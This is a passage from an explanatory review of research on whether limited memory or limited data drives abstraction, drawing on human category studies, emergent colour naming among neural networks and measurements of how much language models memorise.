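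These fits show that people's answers often resemble those of an optimal code. They are weaker evidence that limited capacity is the reason, because Imel and Zaslavsky inferred the capacity from the same answers. *A rate-distortion theory analysis of human bounded rational learning* illustrates the difficulty. It analyzes an experiment in which people learned how to respond to various pictures, and did worse when there were more pictures, even with the same amount of practice on each. A model that penalizes complicated policies fits the results about as well as earlier models in which memories decay.

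### Can more capacity produce more general abstractions?

Besides making descriptions finer, extra capacity can make a learner more versatile. *Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence* (Turner, Arumugam and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a simulated agent on a three-by-three grid. The agent starts in the centre and must reach a reward in one of two places. It can observe which place holds the reward, but its internal representation can keep only a limited number of bits about its situation.

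When the two places are at opposite edges, one bit is enough for nearly perfect performance, because the agent only has to know whether to go up or down. Below one bit, performance drops sharply. The agent tends to specialise in reaching whichever reward is closer or more common, and if the two are equally attractive, it goes each way half the time. An agent with enough capacity can do both tasks well by using finer concepts, which treat fewer situations alike.

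Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue that people differ from other primates because the human brain can store more information and transmit more of it between its systems, not because of a special adaptation for language or social reasoning. In their account, this greater capacity makes new kinds of abstraction possible.

Cantlon and Piantadosi's simplest example is the sequence ABAB. A learner that can hold only three letters sees ABA and can't tell that AB repeats. One that can hold four has a chance of finding the rule, which also applies to much longer sequences. Using a model with operations such as repetition and reversal, they compared short sequences with the shortest programs that could generate them. For sequences of up to about four or five items, the program was generally no shorter than the sequence, so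 even an ideal learner could do no better than memorise it. Longer sequences could have programs shorter than the sequences themselves. The exact threshold depends on the available operations, but every such learner needs to hold enough data at once for a pattern to show.

This is structural compression, which means finding a short rule that generates the data, possibly without losing any information. A learner with too little memory can't find the rule and is left with individual examples. This reverses the usual relationship, in which less capacity leads to more abstraction.

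The evidence from animals is suggestive. Six-year-old children took an average of 96 trials to learn to pick the odd one out of three objects with 90% accuracy, compared with 2,208 for chimpanzees and 3,508 for monkeys. Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute part of this gap to instruction.

They also discuss a bonobo and a child who received similar language training from infancy. During nine months of testing, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 morphemes (words or meaningful parts of words), while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. The bonobo could tell "Put some water in the coke" from the reverse, so it understood something about word order. But it had trouble with requests such as "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly", which require remembering several things at once. This suggests that the bonobo was limited more by memory than by grammar.

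Humans and other apes differ in many ways besides capacity, though, and comparisons between species can't hold those other differences constant. Training matters too. Cantlon and Piantadosi report that chimpanzees who had learned symbols for "same" and "different" found it easier to reason about relations between relations than chimpanzees who had not. A symbol lets an animal treat a whole relation as one item, so a good code can partly make up for limited memory.

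## Why do experts use finer categories than beginners?

Experts and beginners are easier to compare than people and other apes, because they all have human brains and the same person can be an expert in one subject and a beginner in another. People make finer distinctions in the subject they know best. If limited capacity alone decided how coarse categories are, a bird expert who knows little about dogs would divide up birds and dogs equally finely.

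### The basic level

You can call the same object furniture, a chair or a kitchen chair. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, found that people strongly prefer the middle option, which the researchers named the basic level. They saw it as a compromise that yields "the most information for the least cognitive load". Narrower categories let you predict more about their members, but making every possible distinction wastes effort on differences that don't matter.

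In one study, 200 students listed the attributes of things, and the researchers counted an attribute only if at least six of the 20 students given a word mentioned it. "Furniture" got three attributes. "Chair", "table" and "lamp" averaged nine, and narrower categories such as "kitchen chair" averaged 10.3. Most of the increase in attributes therefore occurs between "furniture" and categories like "chair".

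Other students heard a name and then confirmed that a picture matched it. They took 535 milliseconds on average for basic names, 591 for more general names and 659 for more specific ones. When students could name pictures however they liked, they used the basic name in 1,595 of 1,618 answers, although a separate test showed that students knew the general names and most of the specific ones.

The preference doesn't seem to come only from learning words. Three-year-olds had to pick the two pictures out of three that showed the same kind of thing. They were right 99% of the time when the pair came from one basic category, such as two cats, but only 55% of the time when the pair shared only a general category, such as a car and a train. Yet they correctly named only 65% of the basic pairs.

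Anthropologists had reported that people naturally group plants at the level of oak and maple, so Rosch and colleagues expected "oak", "trout" and "eagle" to be basic. But the students they tested treated "tree", "fish" and "bird" as basic, possibly because they knew little about nature. One student, a former airplane mechanic, listed far more attributes of planes than the others did, and pictured planes from below, with their engines, rather than from the top or side.

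Proffitt (1997), in *Expertise Effects on the Biological Basic Level*, repeated earlier research on the basic level with tree experts, experienced birdwatchers and undergraduates. The study mostly replicated the earlier results for non-biological categories, but for plants and animals it found no level that met the criteria for being basic. The basic level is therefore clearer for chairs and hammers than for birds, which are the subject of some of the best-known research on expertise.

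### Bird experts and dog experts

Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, recruited 12 bird experts and 12 dog experts for each of three experiments, all with at least ten years' experience. Everyone answered questions about both birds and dogs, so each group served as the beginners in the other group's subject.

In the first experiment, people listed the characteristics of animals, birds, dogs, and particular species and breeds. Tanaka and Taylor counted a characteristic as new if the person had not already listed it for a more general category. People added about eight new behaviours, body parts, colours and sizes for "bird" or "dog", whether or not they were experts on that animal. They also added about eight for a species or breed in their own subject, but fewer than six for one in the other subject. About three-quarters of the characteristics they gave for a species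 or breed were listed for no other, so experts knew more ways to tell the animals apart.

In the second experiment, people had to name pictures quickly. In their own subject, they gave the species or breed 57% of the time and said "bird" or "dog" 43% of the time. In the other subject, the figures were 21% and 76%. Vocabulary doesn't explain this difference, because people could give the specific name for nearly all the pictures when asked.

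The third experiment measured how long people took to confirm that a name matched a picture:

| Task | Species or breed (ms) | "Bird" or "dog" (ms) | "Animal" (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog experts judging dogs | 608 | 630 | 753 |
| Bird experts judging birds | 635 | 616 | 704 |
| Dog experts judging birds | 824 | 737 | 826 |
| Bird experts judging dogs | 731 | 638 | 665 |

Outside their own subject, experts took about 90 milliseconds longer to confirm the specific name than the basic one. Within their subject, the times differed by only about 20 milliseconds. They confirmed the specific name slightly faster than the basic one for dogs, and slightly slower for birds.

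How experts use their knowledge also affects how fine their categories are. Bird experts named the species 74% of the time, while dog experts named the breed only 40% of the time. Tanaka and Taylor point out that identifying species quickly is almost the definition of birdwatching, while dog experts tend to specialise in handling, training or breeding one or two breeds. Only one of the dog experts had worked directly with the breeds in the pictures.

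### Putting a number on usefulness

A good category should tell you a lot about its members, which on its own favours very narrow categories, because you can be surer that a robin flies than that a bird does. It should also be easy to infer from a feature, but this favours very broad categories, since anything with wings is at least as likely to be an animal as to be a bird. Gluck and Corter (1985), in *Information, Uncertainty, and the Utility of Categories*, proposed a measure called category utility, which can be highest for categories between these extremes.

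Imagine someone guessing the features of an object they can't see. Category utility is the expected improvement in their guesses when they learn that the object belongs to category c:

P(c) × Σ [P(f|c)² − P(f)²], summed over the features f

P(c) is how common the category is, P(f) is how common the feature is overall, and P(f|c) is how common it is within the category. The squares come from assuming that people guess a feature as often as it occurs. If 60% of newspapers have a picture on the front page, a person guesses "picture" for 60% of newspapers and is right about 60% of those, so they correctly detect a picture in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of all cases. Experiments on guessing suggest that people tend to match frequencies in this way, even though always guessing the more common outcome would be right more often.

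*Explaining Basic Categories* (Corter and Gluck, 1992) illustrates the measure with newspapers. Suppose that a third of newspapers are tabloids, and that 90% of tabloids have front-page pictures, compared with 60% of all newspapers. Squaring those percentages gives the category "tabloid" a score of 0.33 × (0.81 − 0.36), or about 0.15. Black ink adds nothing to the score because all newspapers use it.

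Corter and Gluck compare levels of a hierarchy by averaging the category scores at each level. This average equals the total improvement in guessing divided by the number of categories.

In a small example, eight equally common items form two groups of four, and each group contains two pairs. Every item has five features. One has two versions and shows which group the item belongs to. Three have four versions each and show which pair it belongs to. The last has two versions and differs between the two members of a pair. Someone who knows nothing about an item will guess an average of 0.5 + 3 × 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75 features correctly. Someone who knows its pair is certain of the first four features and has an even chance of guessing the last, for an average of 4.5.

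| Level | Categories | Features guessed correctly | Improvement | Improvement per category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 2 | 3 | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| Pairs | 4 | 4.5 | 2.75 | 0.6875 |
| Single items | 8 | 5 | 3.25 | 0.406 |

The pairs score highest, so they would be the basic level. Without the division, the single items would score highest, and no other choice of features could make a coarser level score higher, because knowing exactly which item you have never makes your guesses worse on average. The preference for a middle level therefore depends on a penalty for having more categories.

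Now suppose that the learner becomes an expert and notices m more features, each with a different version for every item. Each new feature adds 3/8 to the improvement from knowing the pair and 7/8 to the improvement from knowing the item. The scores become

pairs: (2.75 + 0.375m)/4

single items: (3.25 + 0.875m)/8

These are equal at m = 18, so single items become better than pairs when the learner picks up a nineteenth new feature. The penalty for categories is unchanged, and the finer level is now better because the learner knows more. In Tanaka and Taylor's study, most of the extra characteristics that experts knew were likewise at the level of species and breeds.

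The number 18 depends heavily on how the penalty is calculated. Suppose instead that we penalise the learner for each bit, as in rate-distortion theory, and subtract the value of one correct guess per bit. Identifying the group takes one bit, the pair two and the item three, so the learner's net gains are 0.25, 0.75 and 0.25. Pairs are still best, but single items overtake them as soon as there are two new features. Under both rules, knowledge favours finer categories, but the amount of knowledge needed differs.

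### Does the measure predict what people prefer?

The best tests use invented categories, because the experimenter can decide in advance which features go together. In 1983, Hoffmann and Ziessler taught people three hierarchies of simple drawings, each with two general categories, four intermediate ones and eight individual drawings. People were quickest with the general categories in one hierarchy, the intermediate ones in another and the individual drawings in the third. Category utility correctly predicts the quickest level in two of these hierarchies and gives a tie in the other. Gluck and Corter found that a version that also counts the information gained from learning that something is *not* in a category ranked all three levels correctly in every hierarchy.

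The evidence from everyday categories is weaker. Corter and Gluck used feature lists from Rosch and colleagues' research on fruit, furniture and musical instruments, and found that all nine basic categories scored higher than the levels above and below them. But the top level was bound to score zero, because learning that something is a fruit doesn't help when all the options are fruits. When they added an imaginary contrasting category to each hierarchy, the measure was right in only five of the nine cases.

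Corter and Gluck didn't derive their division by the number of categories from a measured limit on memory, and this penalty on extra categories could have another source. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that builds a hierarchy one example at a time, choosing whichever change gives the most mutual information between categories and features. It treats each category as if it also contained a few imaginary examples with every possible feature value. A category with few real examples therefore makes vague predictions, which reduces the benefit of very small categories. As real examples accumulate, the imaginary ones matter less and finer categories become more useful.

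On this account, beginners would have coarse categories even with plenty of room to store more, because they have seen too few birds. MacLellan and colleagues report that the program matches people's behaviour in three classic experiments at least as well as older models do. However, people in those experiments learned unfamiliar categories in a short time, so the results don't show whether the same thing happens to birdwatchers over ten years.

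### More knowledge, same brain

Expertise shows that categories can become finer without any increase in the brain's total capacity. The same people used fine categories for one kind of animal and coarse ones for the other, and what they knew and wanted to find out also differed between the two. Whole communities can also differ in how fine their categories are. Tanaka and Taylor cite research on the Tzeltal Maya, farmers in Mexico who usually identify a plant as an oak rather than as a tree, and whose children learn many of the specific names first.

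Capacity may still matter. An expert may devote a larger share of a fixed memory to birds, and practice may make fine distinctions quicker to draw. In the example with eight items, learning new features and having a smaller penalty per category can both favour the finest level, and the experiments with experts can't separate these explanations. They also can't show the effect of increasing someone's total capacity, because no participant's total capacity increased.

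Experts keep their coarse categories. In Tanaka and Taylor's study, dog experts still said "dog" 60% of the time, and confirmed that name faster than bird experts did. Tanaka and Philibert (2022), in *The Expertise of Perception*, describe expertise as a downward shift in the level at which people recognise objects, but Tanaka and Taylor noted that the basic level itself need not move. "Dog" is still the most general category whose members have similar shapes, and the expert has only gained quicker access to the level below.

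Keeping the category "bird" takes a birdwatcher little effort, because anyone who recognises a robin already knows that it is a bird. The word is also useful for describing a distant shape in a tree, or for talking to someone who can't tell a robin from a wren. A learner that saw everything clearly and never spoke to beginners would have fewer reasons to keep the category.

### Basic names from vision-language models

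Some AI models that describe pictures also tend to use basic names. In *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025) gave Llama 3.2 Vision and Molmo 28,250 pictures from 565 categories and asked them to describe the main subject in as few words as possible. Llama included the basic name 60% of the time and Molmo 52%. When the prompt told the models to answer as an expert on whatever was in the picture, the figures fell to 54% and 49%.

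These drops are much smaller than the difference among Tanaka and Taylor's participants, who used basic names 76% of the time outside their own subject and 43% within it. They are also harder to interpret, because Sawyer and colleagues checked only whether an answer contained the expected word. A miss could be a more specific name, a more general one, a synonym or a mistake. The expert prompt also made the models begin by stating what kind of expert they were, which left less of the 30-token limit for the description.

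Llama and Molmo both used basic names somewhat more often for living things than for other objects. The expert prompt widened this gap for Llama and almost closed it for Molmo. Sawyer and colleagues connect Llama's result with Johnson and Mervis's 1997 research on people with different levels of expertise, but Molmo's gap changed in the opposite direction.

Imitation can explain the models' overall preference, so the preference doesn't show that machines and people arrive at the same categories because they face similar pressures. The models learned from text that people wrote, and people usually write "dog" under a picture of a dog. A model that predicts such text well will output "dog" too, however fine or coarse its internal categories are. Imitation can also explain the effect of the expert prompt, because experts use more specific words in their writing. The prompt gave the models no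 new knowledge of birds or dogs and no extra capacity. Sawyer and colleagues conclude that the models acquired this behaviour from human data.

The pressures that shaped human language may still be the ultimate cause, but a model can learn their results without being subject to them. Drawings like Hoffmann and Ziessler's would make a better test. If a model was trained equally often on invented names for all three levels and then favored whichever level the features made most useful, it would be hard to argue that the preference was copied from people.

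## What categories do neural networks form when they must communicate?

Networks that have never seen human language can't copy its categories. Researchers can give two of them a task that requires communication and a set of initially meaningless symbols, then check whether the symbols come to group things as human words do. Most of these experiments use colour, because colours vary continuously and languages divide them differently. The human data usually come from the World Color Survey, which recorded how speakers of 110 languages in non-industrialised societies named the same 330 colour chips.

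### How good are human colour words?

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, used the information bottleneck to score each language. In their model, a speaker has a slightly fuzzy idea of a chip's colour, centred on that chip but including its close neighbours. This fuzzy idea is the meaning. The speaker chooses a word, and an ideal listener works out which colours the speaker might have in mind. Each language gets two scores:

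- Complexity is the mutual information between meanings and words, or the rate of the vocabulary.
- Accuracy is the mutual information between words and colours. It is higher when the listener's idea is closer to the speaker's.

A language with a single colour word scores zero on both complexity and accuracy. Giving each of the 330 chips its own word would maximize accuracy, but the complexity would be log₂ 330, or about 8.4 bits, if all chips came up equally often. Each level of complexity has a maximum accuracy, and these maxima form a curve.

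Zaslavsky and colleagues found that all the surveyed languages, and American English, lie close to the curve. On average, a language's accuracy is about 0.18 bits below the maximum for its complexity. The calculation depends on how often people need to talk about each colour, which the researchers estimated from the same naming data. This could make the fit look better than it is, but they got the 0.18 figure by testing languages they had left out of the estimate.

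The result extends beyond colour. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) lists studies that apply the same method to pronouns, tense and words such as "this" and "that". But the theory doesn't predict how complex a language should be, because every point on the curve is efficient, including the point for a language with only one word.

### A game with 1,024 words

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, trained pairs of networks, a speaker and a listener, to play this game:

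1. The program picks one of the 330 chips at random and gives its colour coordinates to the speaker.
2. The speaker assigns a probability to each of 1,024 words, and the program draws one and sends it to the listener.
3. The listener receives the word and two chips, the target and a different one, in random order.
4. The listener guesses which chip is the target, and training adjusts the networks to make correct guesses more likely.

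There are more words than chips, so the speaker could give every chip its own name. The training doesn't reward short descriptions or a small vocabulary. The researchers varied the difficulty by setting a minimum distance between the two chips, and analysed the 60 runs in which the networks reached at least 95% success.

The resulting naming systems were about as close to the curve as human languages are. Their complexity ranged from 0.84 to 2.8 bits, roughly the same range as in the survey, although English is more complex than any of them. For comparison, a system of four equally common words with sharp boundaries has a complexity of 2 bits. Games whose chips were more similar tended to produce more complex systems, but the effect was gradual.

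The networks stopped well short of perfect play. Chaabouni and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to build naming systems that never failed, and compared the simplest of these with the networks' most successful systems:

| Minimum distance between chips | Networks' complexity (bits) | Networks' success | Complexity needed for 100% success (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20th percentile of all distances | 2.50 | 95.5% | 5.39 |
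| 50th percentile | 2.68 | 98.8% | 3.75 |
| 80th percentile | 2.24 | 98.8% | 3.12 |

In the hardest game, eliminating the last 4.5% of errors would take more than twice as many bits.

*Translation from the Information Bottleneck Perspective* (2026) interprets β as the number of extra bits of complexity that a system on the curve needs to gain one more bit of accuracy. Chaabouni and colleagues find that β is between 1 and 1.14 for both people and networks, so nearly every bit of complexity still improves accuracy. Much finer words would increasingly mark differences that the speaker was unsure about.

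### Widening the channel

To find out why the networks' systems were so simple, Chaabouni and colleagues varied the messages the speaker sent during training. In one version, it sent a single word. In the others, it sent a weighted blend of words, and a setting called the temperature controlled how even the blend was. A blend can carry more information than a single word because its exact proportions can vary. All the speakers had to use single words during testing.

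The pairs that trained with single words developed the simplest systems. Complexity rose as the blends became smoother, and at the highest of these temperatures the systems were also clearly less efficient. At still higher temperatures, the pairs rarely succeeded at the game. This supports the idea that a narrow channel produces coarse categories. It is stronger evidence than a comparison between species or between experts and beginners, because the researchers changed the channel themselves.

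But the single-word channel had more than enough capacity, in Shannon's sense, to identify any chip. A choice among 1,024 words can carry 10 bits, and the networks used about a quarter of that. The difficulty of learning to use the channel seems to have limited them. When messages are single words, the training method can't trace the listener's errors back through the message to the speaker, so the speaker has to learn by trial and error. That isn't the whole explanation, because even among the pairs that trained with blends, less blending gave simpler systems.

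The loss of efficiency is harder to interpret. A speaker that has learned to send blends of words may do badly when it has to choose one, so the result doesn't show that a wide channel is inefficient when the agents can keep using it.

In *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication*, Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues (2020) studied a related game in which the listener must identify the colour from the word alone. They added noise to the channel during training, which reduces its capacity. According to Chaabouni and colleagues, this study also linked more discrete communication with simpler systems.

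More computing power had the opposite effect to widening the channel. When the networks communicated with single words, larger speakers developed even simpler naming systems than smaller ones. Chaabouni and colleagues suggest that the larger networks used their extra power to find codes that needed fewer bits and still worked reasonably well. So when a learner has trouble getting information across, more computing power may make its words coarser.

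### Setting the complexity directly

Tucker, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication*, put the trade-off into the training itself. Their agents maximise

success at the task − error in the listener's reconstruction − λ × complexity

where λ is the price of a bit. The researchers first trained the agents with a low price and then raised it. The agents had 330 signals available throughout, but used fewer of them as bits became more expensive. Their naming systems moved along the curve and passed close to various human languages on the way.

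The formula rewards efficiency, so the agents' efficiency is less informative than their similarity to human languages. On a scale where zero means identical, the average distance from a human language to the nearest agent system was 0.16, compared with 0.42 for agents trained only to succeed at the task. Some of this difference arises because changing λ produces a range of systems, which makes a close match to each language more likely, while the agents trained only for success all ended up with similar complexity.

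Task success and accurate description can require different categories even when the number of words is the same. *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity* (Tucker, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes a passenger who has two words for telling a driver how the steering wheel is turned. If the only aim is to keep the car going straight, the best words mean "straight" and "veering". If the aim is to convey the angle as accurately as possible, each word should cover half the circle, which could mean "left" and "right".

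Tucker and colleagues found that increasing the number of available signals from 9 to 100 in a navigation game let their agents perform almost as well as agents that could send continuous messages. But according to the 2025 paper, having more signals makes communication less like human language, as well as more informative.

### Efficient systems that no one uses

Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2024), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, show that efficiency alone does not determine how people name colours. They made 800 artificial naming systems, each matching some human language in complexity, by picking three to ten colour chips at random and giving each a word that applied mostly to nearby colours. These systems tended to be more efficient than the human ones, yet 38% were unlike any language in the survey. The exact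 percentage depends on a cut-off for "unlike" that the researchers based on three examples, but there are clearly many efficient ways to divide up colours that people don't use.

They then looked for a process that leads to human colour categories. In their simulation, each generation has a new speaker and a new listener. The speaker learns from 300 examples of the previous speaker's naming, the two networks practise a colour game together, and the speaker then produces examples for the next generation. Because the examples can repeat, a speaker sees fewer than 200 of the 330 chips on average and has to generalise to the rest.

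When the networks both learned and communicated, their category systems became efficient and usually resembled human ones. The systems' complexity stayed within the human range even when 100 words were available. Without the communication game, the systems were often too simple, and about 6% used one word for everything. With communication but no later generations, many were more complex than the system of any language in the survey.

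Carlsson and colleagues also started the process from the 302 random systems that were efficient but unlike human languages. The average distance to the nearest human language fell from 0.38 to 0.25, while efficiency improved slightly. For languages with three colour terms, the theoretical optimum differs from the systems people use, and most simulations ended up near the human systems.

Ease of learning alone doesn't explain the human systems either. Carlsson and colleagues built systems that divided colours only by hue, ignoring lightness. Networks generalised these at least as well as human systems, but the hue-only systems were inefficient.

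A limit on bits affects how many distinctions a vocabulary makes, but which ones it makes also depends on what the speakers are trying to do and how they pass the vocabulary on. Machines that can copy each other's vocabulary exactly wouldn't need to relearn it from a few hundred examples, so they would lose one of the pressures that keep human colour words simple. They might settle on finer words, or on equally coarse words with different boundaries.

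### Networks that start with human words

Vision-language models learn colour words from people instead of inventing them. In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) showed 957 colours to models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and asked for the name of each colour 100 times. All the models used the same 21 terms, which accounted for 67.7% of their answers. These were the 11 basic terms from classic studies of human colour naming, plus peach, magenta, lavender, teal, turquoise, olive, maroon, tan, coral and beige.

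The classic studies counted only basic terms, and many English speakers also use "teal" and "beige", so the difference between 21 and 11 doesn't show that the models have finer categories than people. *Colour in Translation* points out that most computer models of colour naming assume a universal set of at most eleven categories. The number of shared terms also depends on the language of the question. Gomez-Villa and colleagues found 22 in Chinese, 13 in Spanish and 6 in French, which they attribute mainly to differences in training data.

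Larger models did not use steadily finer words. Gomez-Villa and colleagues compared versions of one model with the same visual component but language components of different sizes. The 21 shared terms made up 73% of answers at 1 billion parameters, 60% at 8 billion and 79% at 14 billion.

Human words can change meaning when neural networks use them with each other. Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, taught networks the names that people had used to pick out one colour from three. The networks then practised the same task in pairs. Their success rate rose from 87% to 94%, but many words came to cover scattered patches of colour. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues drew the smallest convex region around all the colours a word applied to and calculated the share of that region the word covered. The average share fell from 0.60 to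 0.24, compared with 0.32 for people.

A private code that works for two partners is harder to maintain with many. When each speaker practised with 30 listeners in turn, coverage rose to 0.31. Adding extra examples of rare colour names to the initial training raised it to 0.37 and increased the vocabulary from about 22 words to 30. Zhang and colleagues consider this combination the most human-like overall, but speakers with one listener and even more examples of rare names came closer to the human vocabulary of 49 words, so the ranking depends on the measure. Even with 30 listeners and the extra examples, the typical colour for each word was still about three times as far from the human one as it had been before the networks practised together.

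### Coarse words, finer distinctions

These vocabularies don't show how finely a network represents colour internally. In the model of Zaslavsky and colleagues, each of the 330 chips has its own meaning, and compression happens when the speaker chooses a word. Chaabouni and colleagues likewise gave their speakers the coordinates of each colour. A speaker that uses the same word for two blues may still represent them differently, just as a person can distinguish two shades without having a separate word for each.

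People can also combine words when one isn't enough. Some vision-language models do the same, making finer distinctions mainly by adding words such as "light" and "dark" to common colour names. A small vocabulary therefore limits what one word can convey more than it limits what a speaker can describe.

Categories can also form without communication. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* describes colour categories in a network trained only to recognise objects. To find the boundaries between categories, the researchers retrained the network's output layer on selected colours and tested how it sorted others.

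*Vision Language Models Inherit Human Color Perception* tested how well Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B could tell similar colours apart. Across more than 68,000 trials, a formula designed to match human vision predicted their performance better than differences in pixel values did. The models receive exact pixel values, and tasks such as spotting the odd one out don't require colour names, so a lack of words can't easily explain the pattern. However, a model that answers wrongly may still represent the difference internally and fail to use it.

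## Is it scarce memory or scarce data that forces abstraction?

A learner with unlimited memory might still have to group things, because it has seen too few examples to tell real differences from chance. Genewein and Braun, who attribute abstraction to limited capacity, acknowledge that a small sample can impose the same kind of limit. The two explanations often predict similar categories, but they predict different results when a learner gets more memory but no more experience.

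Suppose you want to know how long different varieties of apple keep. Keeping times vary with a standard deviation of five days within a variety, but the averages for different varieties vary with a standard deviation of only one day. You have tried two apples from each of 100 varieties and remember every one. Estimating each variety's average from its own two apples gives a mean squared error of 12.5, while using the average of all 200 apples for every variety gives about 1.1. Separate averages become more accurate only once you have tried about 25 apples of each variety.

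Blending the two averages is better still. After n apples of a variety, its own average gets a weight of n/(n + 25), which is 7% after two apples and 80% after 100. Someone who can do this never has to merge the varieties, but will predict nearly the same thing for all of them until more data come in. So scarce data make fine categories almost useless, but don't strictly force a learner to give them up.

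### How many categories can a sample support?

Still and Bialek, in *How many clusters?*, apply this reasoning to the information bottleneck. If you know the true probabilities, dividing a category never reduces the information you have about whatever you want to predict. In a finite sample, though, dividing a category also appears to add information when the difference is pure coincidence. For C categories, K possible outcomes and N observations, the usual estimate of this spurious information is

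(K − 1)(C − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits

With 10 outcomes and 1,000 observations, each extra category adds about 0.0065 bits by chance. With 10,000 observations, it adds a tenth as much. So if splitting a category seems to add 0.004 bits, that gain is less than you would expect from chance with 1,000 observations, but worth taking seriously with 10,000.

Still and Bialek subtract the spurious information and choose the number of categories that leaves the most information. They tested this on 50 simulated objects, each of which produced numbers from one of five bell curves with different spreads. The method found four categories with 100 observations per object, and all five with 200 or more. They had set no penalty for using more bits, so only a lack of data can explain why the method missed the fifth category.

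Another simulation scattered N points around a ring and grouped 50 vertical strips by the heights of the points in them. Up to a few thousand points, the best number of categories grew roughly as N^(2/3), so eight times as much data supported four times as many categories. The number then levelled off at about 25, because each strip on the left of the ring predicts the same heights as its mirror image on the right. That leaves only 25 different predictions to make, and no amount of data would justify separating the pairs.

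Still and Bialek also show that when items can belong partly to several categories, each sample size implies a best penalty on retaining information. For a given rate, doubling the sample halves that penalty. It is therefore hard to tell from a learner's categories alone whether it was short of capacity or data.

### Simple models for short experiments

Physicists also use theories that leave out most of the detail. In *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model*, Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues (2017) argue that limited data are enough to justify this. They state that their argument does not rely on human limitations or on the difficulty of simulating 10²³ electrons.

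Their method is to choose, before an experiment, which possible values of the unknown quantities to consider, so that the results will provide as much information as possible about which value is right. For a single coin toss, the best choice is to consider just two possibilities, that the coin always lands heads and that it always lands tails. The toss then provides exactly one bit. With more tosses, it is worth considering probabilities of heads in between, and with unlimited tosses the possibilities merge into a continuous range.

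Mattingly and colleagues' main example is a radioactive source containing two isotopes with unknown decay rates. When the measurements are noisy, the best choice gives most of its weight to simpler theories, such as one in which both isotopes decay at the same rate. Telling the rates apart takes about seven times the precision, or 50 times as many repetitions, which they compare to the difference between a week's data and a year's. In more realistic models, even centuries of data would not be enough to measure some quantities without a different kind of experiment.

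The argument depends on accepting their definition of a good starting point. They consider only a limited set of values, which almost certainly excludes the true one, and they may have to change the set when they plan a longer experiment. They think this is appropriate for a theory that deliberately ignores invisible details. Someone could still keep every possibility open, as with the apple varieties, but would have to choose carefully how much weight to give to possibilities that the data can't distinguish.

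### How much can a language model store?

For language models, researchers can measure memory directly. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small networks on random strings. The strings contained no patterns, so a network could predict them better than chance only by memorising them. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, or 11 bits per token, so it took 64 × 11 = 704 bits to specify. The researchers calculated how many bits it would take with the trained network's help and counted the reduction as the amount the network had memorised.

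As they added more strings, storage rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (an adjustable number in the network). Using 32 bits instead of 16 to represent each parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

Other estimates are lower. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained networks on random facts in the form of "Paris is the capital of France". They tuned the training much more thoroughly than earlier researchers and showed the networks each fact up to 40,000 times. In their larger tests, the smallest networks that could learn every fact stored between 2.0 and 2.2 bits per parameter. All these figures depend on the task and the training method, and a better method might store more bits in each parameter.

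At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size that trained on 15 trillion tokens, which they say take up about 7 terabytes. That is nearly 2,000 times what the model can hold, so it can have memorised only a small part of the text. Storing all 7 terabytes would take about 16 trillion parameters. Such a network would be huge but not physically absurd, and Basareh and colleagues note that models are already reaching trillions of parameters.

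Seven terabytes is less than four bits per token, which is closer to the size of well-compressed text. At roughly four bytes per token, the uncompressed text would fill 60 terabytes, and a network would need more than 130 trillion parameters to store it. The seven-terabyte figure is probably more relevant, because a network that predicts text well has to store only what it can't predict.

### Memorising first, generalising later

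Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary text, where a network can memorise passages but can also learn patterns that apply to new text. With small training sets, the networks mostly memorised. Once the training set exceeded a network's capacity, the network memorised individual passages less and predicted new text better. Morris and colleagues suggest that a network without room for every passage has to share information between passages, which leads it to generalise.

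This supports the view that scarce memory forces abstraction, because the turning point depended on the size of the network as well as the amount of text. But other things can also lead a network to generalise.

One reason to think so is double descent. As a network grows while its training data stays the same, its error on new examples may fall, then rise as the network becomes just large enough to fit all the data, then fall again. Morris and colleagues found that this error peaked when the data roughly filled the network's capacity to memorise. Networks can therefore generalise well on both sides of the peak, whether they have too little room to memorise everything or more than enough.

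*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent should disappear with well-chosen restraints on training, and that it generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size. Kim and colleagues used one such restraint, a strong penalty on large weights, to stop larger models from getting worse. At 3.6 bits per parameter, their largest model had room for about 25 bits per token, more than enough to record the training text word for word. This spare memory helped when the penalty discouraged the model from using it to memorise, but was harmful without the penalty.

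### When does a network skip memorising?

The other reason is grokking, in which a network gets nearly all its training examples right long before it can handle new ones. The classic examples use modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Modulo 7, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 is 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. A network can memorise the answers it has seen or find a general method.

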